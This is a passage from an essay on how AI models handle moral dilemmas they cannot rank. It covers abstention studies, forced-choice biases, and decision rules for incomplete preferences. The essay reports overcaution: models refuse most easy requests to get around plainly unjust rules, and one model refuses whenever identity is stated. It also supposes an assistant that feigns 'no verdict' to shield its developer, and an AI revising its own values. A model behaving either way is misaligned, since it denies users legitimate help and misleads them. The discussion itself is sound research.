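Whether a model refuses can also depend on how the prompt is worded, even when the moral choice stays the same. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) tested 14 models on 100 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should report a friend who bullies students. One version of the prompt stated the gender and race of the person concerned, while another required the model to work them out from a logic puzzle. The study counted both refusals and malformed answers as abstentions.

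| Model | Abstentions with identity stated | Abstentions with identity in a hard puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 91.3% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.0% | 8.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.4% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| Each of the other ten models | 0.2% or less | 0.0% |

Nearly all of Command R7B's refusals disappeared when the label was hidden, so it seems to have reacted to the mention of gender and race rather than to the difficulty of the dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained more often when the label was hidden, though some of its abstentions may be malformed answers to a more complicated prompt.

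Gemma 2 9B had the highest abstention rate in the study, 99.2%, on a different question, which asked whether a person of a stated gender and race could be, for example, the friend who bullies students. Refusing to guess from a stereotype is sensible, and it doesn't show whether the model can rank the teacher's options.

The rates near zero also need careful interpretation, because the prompts told the models to answer only with one of the two options. A model that never abstained may just have been following instructions. The dilemmas were hard enough that any two of the three human annotators chose the same action only about two thirds of the time.

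#### Refusing when the case is easy

In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested requests that should have raised almost no moral doubt. They used a language model to generate 1,290 requests for help getting around a rule. In most of them, the rule didn't deserve to be obeyed, for example because the authority behind it was illegitimate, its content was unjust, or someone had applied it retroactively. An AI check removed any case in which a reasonable person wouldn't immediately agree that the rule was unjust. A control group of requests involved fair rules.

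Across 18 configurations, models such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 gave usable help with 24.6% of requests about defective rules. They refused the rest outright or offered sympathy and general information instead. They helped with 4.2% of requests to evade fair rules, so they did distinguish between the two kinds of request, but only slightly. The need for dangerous knowledge explains part of their caution, but they still declined 59.6% of requests that required no such knowledge.

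Responses considered whether the rule deserved to be obeyed in 57.5% of the cases with a defective rule, and in more than half of the refusals. These figures are probably too high, because human reviewers found that the AI judge was generous in counting such discussions. A model that considers the question also may not conclude that the rule is unjust, and it may have other reasons to decline, such as the legal risk to the user. But the cases were designed to be easy, so moral uncertainty can't explain refusals in three out of four of them.

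Models that helped more often did not necessarily show better judgment. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of requests about defective rules, the highest rate, but it also helped with 33.5% of requests about fair rules. One version of GPT-5.4 mini helped with only 7.7% of requests about defective rules. Pattison and colleagues removed the debatable cases, so their study doesn't show what models do when people disagree about whether a rule is just.

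### Having a view and keeping it private

Developers may also want a model to keep its views to itself. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 compares the model's role to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who has to serve people on every side of a dispute. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and not volunteer its opinions on hot-button issues. If a user asks directly, it may politely decline to share its view while acknowledging that it has one. This applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly.

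Under the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should likewise take an objective point of view by default. On questions with several perspectives, they should describe the significant ones fairly and give each attention that reflects its support.

Rules like these govern what a model tells people, and a model can follow them whether or not its values settle the question. Suppose a user asks whether abortion is wrong. A model with a firm verdict could honestly answer "I'd rather not give my view." "I don't know" reports uncertainty, and "neither position is better" makes a claim about ethics that, as Dworkin argued, needs as much support as any other. A user who gets only a polite refusal, or a researcher who counts refusals, can't tell whether the model has a verdict, is uncertain, or judges that neither position is better.

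Discretion towards users may also explain some of the gap between how models respond when writing and when judging. Radharapu and colleagues suggest that efforts to make models give nuanced answers may create only a facade of neutrality, which appears when a model writes but not when it judges.

### What can a forced choice reveal?

Many moral benchmarks avoid this reticence by forcing the model to choose. Forced choices can be informative when one option is clearly better. In the kidney study, people agreed more than 90% of the time when one patient was better on every attribute, and the models reliably picked the same patient. When attributes conflicted, most models sometimes favoured the patient most people had rejected. These disagreements were stable, so the forced choices had revealed real differences between the models' priorities and people's.

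A single forced choice can also be badly misleading. Huang asked models whether they approved of a course of action, such as breaking a moral rule for the greater good, and separately whether they opposed it. A model with a settled view should say yes to one and no to the other, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning mode off, tended to say no to both. It endorsed the greater-good option 91 percentage points less often when "yes" expressed that choice than when "no" did, although Huang could not decode all of its answers. Of the 91 points, 70 came from a bias towards the word "no" and 21 from the order in which the two answers appeared. The model would therefore have appeared to firmly reject sacrificing one person for many if a benchmark had asked only the first question, and to firmly accept it if the benchmark had asked only the second.

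These distortions were concentrated in particular dilemmas. Huang also had each model rate both options on numerical scales, using 24 versions of the question, and took the difference between the ratings as the model's stance. A model's two yes-or-no answers usually matched when it rated one option much higher, but its answer could depend on the wording when the ratings were close. Forced choice is therefore least reliable for comparisons where a model's values might contain a gap.

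Close ratings don't establish a gap, because the model may judge the options equal or be unsure which is better. Ratings are single scores, which can't represent incomparability.

Asking each question both ways and averaging the results removes only some of the distortion. GPT-5.6 Luna passed that check almost perfectly, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral letters, it still leaned towards whichever answer affirmed the statement, with a strength of 0.42 out of a maximum of 1. The leaning shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero, when two fully reworded questions replaced "approve" and "oppose". The correction can therefore depend on how the researcher phrases the questions.

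When models described what they would do in their own words instead of choosing from printed answers, two AI judges agreed that 97.5% of 23,035 responses committed to one course of action. The stances in these responses also matched the numerical ratings well, with a median correlation of 0.87. This is good evidence that models have stable leanings, but weak evidence of how often they would abstain if they were free to, because at least one of the prompts began with "You must decide." Sartre's student would also have named a course of action if told he must decide, and he might have named the same one every time.

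The small-improvement test could separate some of these possibilities, and figures from the kidney study allow a rough version of it. When two 32-year-olds who didn't drink differed only in having one dependant or two, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the patient with two in 52% of its runs. In another pair of 32-year-olds, the patient with two dependants had two drinks a day and the other patient had one drink a day, and Gemini never chose the patient with two dependants. If it had found the first two patients incomparable, a small disadvantage should have left it undecided, so its even split looks more like a tie. But one drink a day may not be a small difference in a transplant decision, and both patients in the second pair drank, which may have changed how much the dependants counted.

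A proper test would present each pair of options in both orders and in more than one wording, and would accept the answers that the options are equal, that either choice is reasonable, or that more information is needed. It would then repeat the question with one option slightly improved. If the model still favored neither option, that would fit the pattern of incomparability, but uncertainty about which option is better could produce the same answers. The researcher would therefore also have to ask the model for its reasons and check whether more information changed its answer.

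## What should an AI do when it has no verdict?

An AI may be right to leave two options unranked and still have to choose between them. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield imagine someone whose mother is in the path of a flood and whose father is in the path of an avalanche. This person has time to save only one of them and has no preference about which, but if they wait for a preference to form, both parents will die.

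Critics of letting an AI return no verdict can object that it must still choose what to do. Doing nothing is also a choice, and it can break an ethical principle or turn out worse than either option. Eckersley, who favours partial orders, calls this the largest difficulty with them. He lists possible responses, such as asking for supervision, choosing at random or searching harder for a better action, and admits that none of them is ideal.

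The objection is right about acting, but it doesn't show that the AI's standard of value must rank everything, because judging and acting can follow separate rules. A rule for acting can depend on other things, such as how much time is left, who has the right to decide and whether the step can be undone. The child can run to the nearer parent without concluding that this parent's life is worth more. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) similarly describes decisions under uncertainty as combining an uncertainty model with a separate decision rule. Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, also suggests that the link between what people prefer and what they may rationally choose is subtler than theorists usually assume.

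### Which options are still acceptable?

A rule for acting can start by discarding options. Maximality discards an option if some other option beats it under every admissible weighting. E-admissibility discards an option unless it is best, or tied for best, under at least one admissible weighting.

These rules always agree when there are two options, but they can differ when there are three. Suppose a town can afford one new building and scores each plan on health and education. Plan A, a clinic, scores (10, 0). Plan B, a library, scores (0, 10). Plan C, a hall with a nurse's room and a few shelves of books, scores (4, 4). Any weight on health from 0.3 to 0.7 is admissible.

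| Plan | Total at w = 0.3 | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, clinic | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| B, library | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| C, hall | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The hall beats the clinic at one end of the range and the library at the other. No other plan beats it across the whole range, so maximality allows it. But the hall is never the best plan. The clinic scores 10w and the library scores 10(1 − w), so one of them always scores at least 5, which is more than the hall does. E-admissibility therefore excludes the hall, and would do so even if every weight from 0 to 1 were admissible.

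Troffaes (2018) gives a similar example in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, with a range of probabilities in place of the range of weights. A coin's chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, another pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a safe option pays 2.35 either way. The safe option is maximal, but it is not the best option at any probability in the range. Someone who chooses the first bet with 20% probability and the second with 80% can expect 2.4 whichever way the coin lands, more than the safe 2.35. Troffaes concludes that perhaps we should not call the safe option optimal. No random mixture can beat an E-admissible option in this way.

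The town could likewise toss a coin between the clinic and the library, which gives an average of 5 on each value. If it is willing to do that, maximality excludes the hall too. But the residents will get only a clinic or only a library, and some may prefer the hall because they think it especially bad to neglect either value completely. In that case the scores leave out something the residents care about. If the town counts the square root of each score, so that the first few points matter most, the hall gets 2 at equal weights and the other plans get about 1.6. The hall is then E-admissible. So E-admissibility is the better rule when the scores include everything that matters, and maximality is safer when the designers suspect that they don't.

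An AI also needs more than pairwise verdicts to apply E-admissibility. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) points out that this rule defines a set of acceptable options without first defining preferences between pairs. The hall is acceptable when compared with the clinic alone or the library alone, but not when all three are options. A system that stored only "no verdict" for each pair would have discarded the scores it needs to exclude the hall.

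Neither rule chooses between the clinic and the library. A more cautious rule picks the plan whose lowest score in the range is highest. That plan is the hall, whose lowest score is 4, compared with 3 for each of the others. Troffaes notes that this rule usually selects a single option even when the decision-maker knows nothing about the probabilities. A developer can use the rule to decide how an AI acts, but shouldn't present its choice as a discovery about value.

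### Keeping things as they are

The economist Truman Bewley, in *Knightian Decision Theory*, dropped the completeness axiom and added an assumption of inertia, under which a person leaves the status quo only for an alternative they prefer to it. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) gives the example of a doctor who switches from an established treatment to a new one only if there are good reasons to do so. For an AI with a range of weightings, inertia means making a change only if the change is better under all of them.

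The rule suits changes that are expensive or hard to undo. It also stops an agent from swapping its apple for an orange when it can't rank the two, so the agent avoids the swaps that would cost it a penny. The two pizza eaters in *Why Not Subagents?* follow much the same rule, since either can veto a change. But having gaps doesn't imply inertia, because an agent that can't rank two options could just as well switch. *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), a published version of Bewley's theory, treats defending the rationality of inertia as a central task.

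Inertia can preserve a poor arrangement that does well on one extreme weighting. Suppose an assistant's standard reply to novelists is the kind reply B, and someone proposes the improved frank reply A++. A++ scores higher over about 81% of the admissible range, but the assistant would keep sending B. If A++ had been the standard reply, the assistant would have kept A++.

Sometimes the status quo doesn't settle the choice. The child of the endangered parents would rather save either parent than lose both, so Bewley's rule allows a rescue but doesn't determine which parent to save. A novelist waiting for a first reply has no existing reply to treat as the status quo.

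### A small bonus on an unknown prize

Rules for acting without a verdict must also deal with chance. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) raised a puzzle called opaque sweetening, which Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* presents using two closed boxes. A fair coin toss decided which box holds a voucher for a skiing holiday and which holds one for a beach holiday. A traveller can't rank the holidays, and adding $20 to either wouldn't change that. Someone now adds $20 to the larger box.

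| Box | If the coin landed heads | If it landed tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger | Skiing + $20 | Beach + $20 |
| Regular | Beach | Skiing |

It seems obvious that the traveller should take the larger box. Before the $20 was added, both boxes offered the same prizes with the same chances, so they were equally good. The $20 improves the larger box whichever way the coin landed, so that box should now be better. But the traveller also knows that they don't prefer its contents to those of the regular box. If the coin landed heads, for example, the choice is between skiing with $20 and the beach, and they have no preference.

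Doody shows that no theory that allows gaps can satisfy all the principles involved. One of them is that nobody has to prefer an option that can't turn out better than its rival. Bales and colleagues defend a similar principle, that an action is permissible if, however things turn out, its result is no worse than those of the alternatives. On their view, the traveller may take either box. A common argument for this view is that the traveller would have no preference if they knew how the coin had landed, so not knowing shouldn't require them to have one.

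Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reply that we can't always copy the attitudes we would have with full information. Suppose both boxes hold a skiing voucher and a coin toss has put $20 in one of them. With full information, the traveller would prefer the box with the money, but until they know which box that is, they should be indifferent. Francis and Gustafsson also compare the reasons for each choice. If the prizes are careers as a lawyer and a poet, and the bonus is a dollar of salary, both gambles offer the same chance of the more fulfilling career. One pays a dollar more on average, and nothing favours the other. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) supports the same choice.

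If an AI reaches a verdict only when all weightings agree, the dispute is over whether it should average over chance before it compares options. Suppose an assistant can use a coin toss that sends A on heads and B on tails, or one that sends the improved reply B+ on heads and A+ on tails. If it averages over the coin first, the improved toss scores (6.5, 5.5) and the original scores (6, 5), so the improved toss is better under every weighting. If it compares the replies separately for heads and for tails, it gets no verdict in either case. Averaging first seems right, especially for a system that answers thousands of novelists. About half will get a frank reply and half a kind one with either toss, and the improved toss makes both kinds better.

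A developer can take this side before philosophers agree. Bales and colleagues hold only that the traveller may leave the bonus, so an AI that always takes it complies with their principle as well as Hare's. They also find plausible a stronger principle, which requires an agent to choose an action that is never worse over one that is sometimes worse. Francis and Gustafsson use an example with three equally likely states to show that a principle of this kind requires choices that form a cycle.

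| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Skiing + $20 | Beach | Skiing |
| G2 | Skiing | Skiing + $20 | Beach |
| G3 | Beach | Skiing | Skiing + $20 |

G1 gives a better prize than G2 in the first state, and the traveller can't rank their prizes in the other states, so the principle favours G1. It also favours G2 over G3 and G3 over G1 for the same reason, although all three gambles offer the same prizes with the same chances.

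### Asking, tossing a coin, waiting and finding out more

An assistant that can't rank a frank reply against a kind one can ask the novelist what sort of feedback she wants. She has the right to decide, she can answer quickly, and waiting does little harm. According to Wang, Chang recommends this for hard choices in general, and wants a machine that faces one to stop and wait for human input.

In a self-driving car, waiting for human input could kill someone. At 30 metres per second, a driver who needs five seconds to look up and understand the road travels 150 metres before making any decision. Wang thinks the same problem probably arises in algorithmic trading, healthcare and military uses. In such cases, people can still decide in advance. At present, engineers tune a car's weights for practical reasons, and Wang points out that nobody claims the result is a defensible judgment about how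 to share out risk. A public body could make that judgment before the car leaves the factory.

Asking a person also helps less when that person is undecided too. Eckersley warns that people often miss important ethical principles and may not question a decision-support tool enough. For systems that assign each action a probability of being best, he suggests taking the most probable one if it leads the runner-up by some margin, and asking otherwise. With a margin of 20 percentage points, the system would act on a 70–30 split and ask about a 55–45 split. This works when one option is better and the system doesn't know which, but if two options are truly incomparable, there is no fact about which is better for the probabilities to describe.

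Choosing at random is quick and easy, and Wang thinks it entirely appropriate for choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. It can also be fairer than a fixed habit. Eckersley notes that a system that samples from well-supported actions will at least not favour the same objectives every time.

Random choice works badly when decisions have to fit together. If an assistant tossed a coin to decide how frankly to comment on each of a novel's twenty chapters, the author couldn't tell whether chapter five was worse than chapter four or had just received franker comments. The assistant should toss once and stick to the result. Tossing a coin also seems wrong for a choice as grave as the one Sartre's student faced. Wang adds that randomizing breaks the causal link between an agent's internal state and its actions, and so partly releases the agent from accountability. That matters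 less if people remain answerable for choosing the method and for the options it covers.

Waiting can keep both options available. If the town will have the same money next year, it can rent out the site and give residents time to think, much as Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligent AI to leave humanity's future open. But a hospital can't keep a donated liver until its ethics committee agrees, because the organ deteriorates. Keeping options open also isn't always neutral. A valley can be flooded later but not easily restored, so an AI that always chose the reversible option would favor conservation whenever a dam was proposed.

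More information helps when it could produce a verdict, as checking reply A's claim about the book trade could. But if the assistant already knows that A's honesty score is between 7.9 and 8.1, a more exact score would not produce a verdict. It should then stop checking and look for a reply that beats both A and B, such as C.

### Should an AI be able to commit itself?

Chang thinks that when the reasons the world gives people don't settle a hard choice, they can also commit themselves to one option and so give themselves a new reason for it. The student might commit himself to the Free French and become someone for whom that cause comes first. He would do this without discovering that it was better all along and without flipping a coin.

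Wang agrees that people can resolve hard choices, which Wang defines as moving from no preference to a preference by deliberating, without learning any new facts. Picking at random doesn't resolve a hard choice, because the agent still has no preference afterwards. Applying a ready-made formula doesn't resolve it either. Wang thinks AI agents can't resolve hard choices, even if they can recognise them, and calls this the Resolution Problem. Some systems modify their own reward models, but they do so under higher-level rules that people designed for human purposes.

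In the novel example, resolving the gap could mean narrowing the range of admissible weights. Suppose the assistant thinks about what a critic owes a writer and comes to accept only weights on honesty from 0.55 to 0.7. Reply A then beats B by between 0.4 and 1.6 points, so the assistant has a verdict. The difficult question is whether the assistant should be free to narrow the range in this way.

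Wang sees a case for letting an AI resolve hard choices itself where asking a person is impractical and a random choice is unsuitable. Wang argues that if we ever hold AI agents accountable for hard choices, they will have to resolve them rather than pick arbitrarily, but calls this a big "if". Wang also lists serious risks. An agent that can revise its objectives may drift towards goals people don't share, its decisions become harder to explain, and some trade-offs may be for people to make even if a machine could make them well. Wang offers these considerations as a framework for assessing the technology and doesn't reach an overall verdict.

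The risks seem greater than the benefits for now, because an AI can get much of the practical value of a commitment without changing its values. It can record a plan, such as giving frank comments on this manuscript, and follow it from chapter to chapter. The novelist can see the plan and cancel it, and it doesn't carry over to the next novelist. A person's commitment mainly reshapes their own life, but narrowing an AI's range of weights would affect everyone who uses the system, most of whom had no part in the deliberation.

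Chang's account also gives a reason to leave many hard choices with the user. If an AI resolved the student's dilemma by revising its own priorities, the student would get a recommendation without committing himself to anything.

### What abstaining costs

Someone who asks an assistant to choose between two similar hotels may want to be spared the decision, so "Neither is better" is accurate but not very useful. The assistant could say that it finds no overall winner, then pick one and make clear that the pick is arbitrary. When more is at stake, it can withhold an overall verdict and still help a lot by ruling out options that are worse than another and explaining what the person would give up by choosing each remaining one.

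Abstaining can also overwhelm the people who receive the deferred cases. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions a day and defers 5% of them. At two minutes each, those 5,000 cases would fill about 21 eight-hour shifts. Five reviewers would have only about 29 seconds per case. They may start approving whichever option appears first on the screen, in which case the outcome would depend on the order of the options.

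Defaults can have the same effect. *Nudges and incomplete preferences* (2022) argues that a common model of choice leaves out people who have no settled rate for trading one consideration against another. Such people have no preference that would lead them to change a default that merely saves them effort, so whoever sets the default largely determines the outcome. If a company made data sharing the default in its app and had its assistant stay neutral between privacy and convenience, most users would share their data. To detect this, a developer can repeat the comparison with the other option as the default. If the system would keep either one, the default is determining the outcome, and users should know that.

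People who gain from the lack of a verdict can also try to bring it about. Suppose a company's assistant sends novelists the kind reply B because flattered customers keep subscribing. Reply C beats B under every weight on honesty, w, from 0.3 to 0.7. Its lead is 7w − 1, so B wins only if w is below one seventh. The company now persuades those who maintain the standard to admit a weight of 0.1, out of respect for people who care mostly about kindness. At that weight B leads by 0.3, so the verdict for C disappears. Under Bewley's rule the assistant goes on sending B, and the company never had to argue that B was better. Dworkin's demand for an argument would help prevent this, because the company would have to defend 0.1 as a reasonable weight for everyone the standard covers. A public record of who proposed each weighting would help too.

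A developer might also have its assistant return "no verdict" to avoid an awkward question, such as whether a rival's cheaper product would suit a customer better. Users would struggle to notice this, since models already decline questions for reasons unrelated to moral doubt. One remedy is to require an assistant that returns no verdict to name the conflicting values and the weights at which each option wins. For the novelist's replies, it could report that B wins when honesty gets less than half the weight and A wins when honesty gets more. An assistant protecting its developer would have to invent such a conflict, and the customer or an auditor could check the scores.
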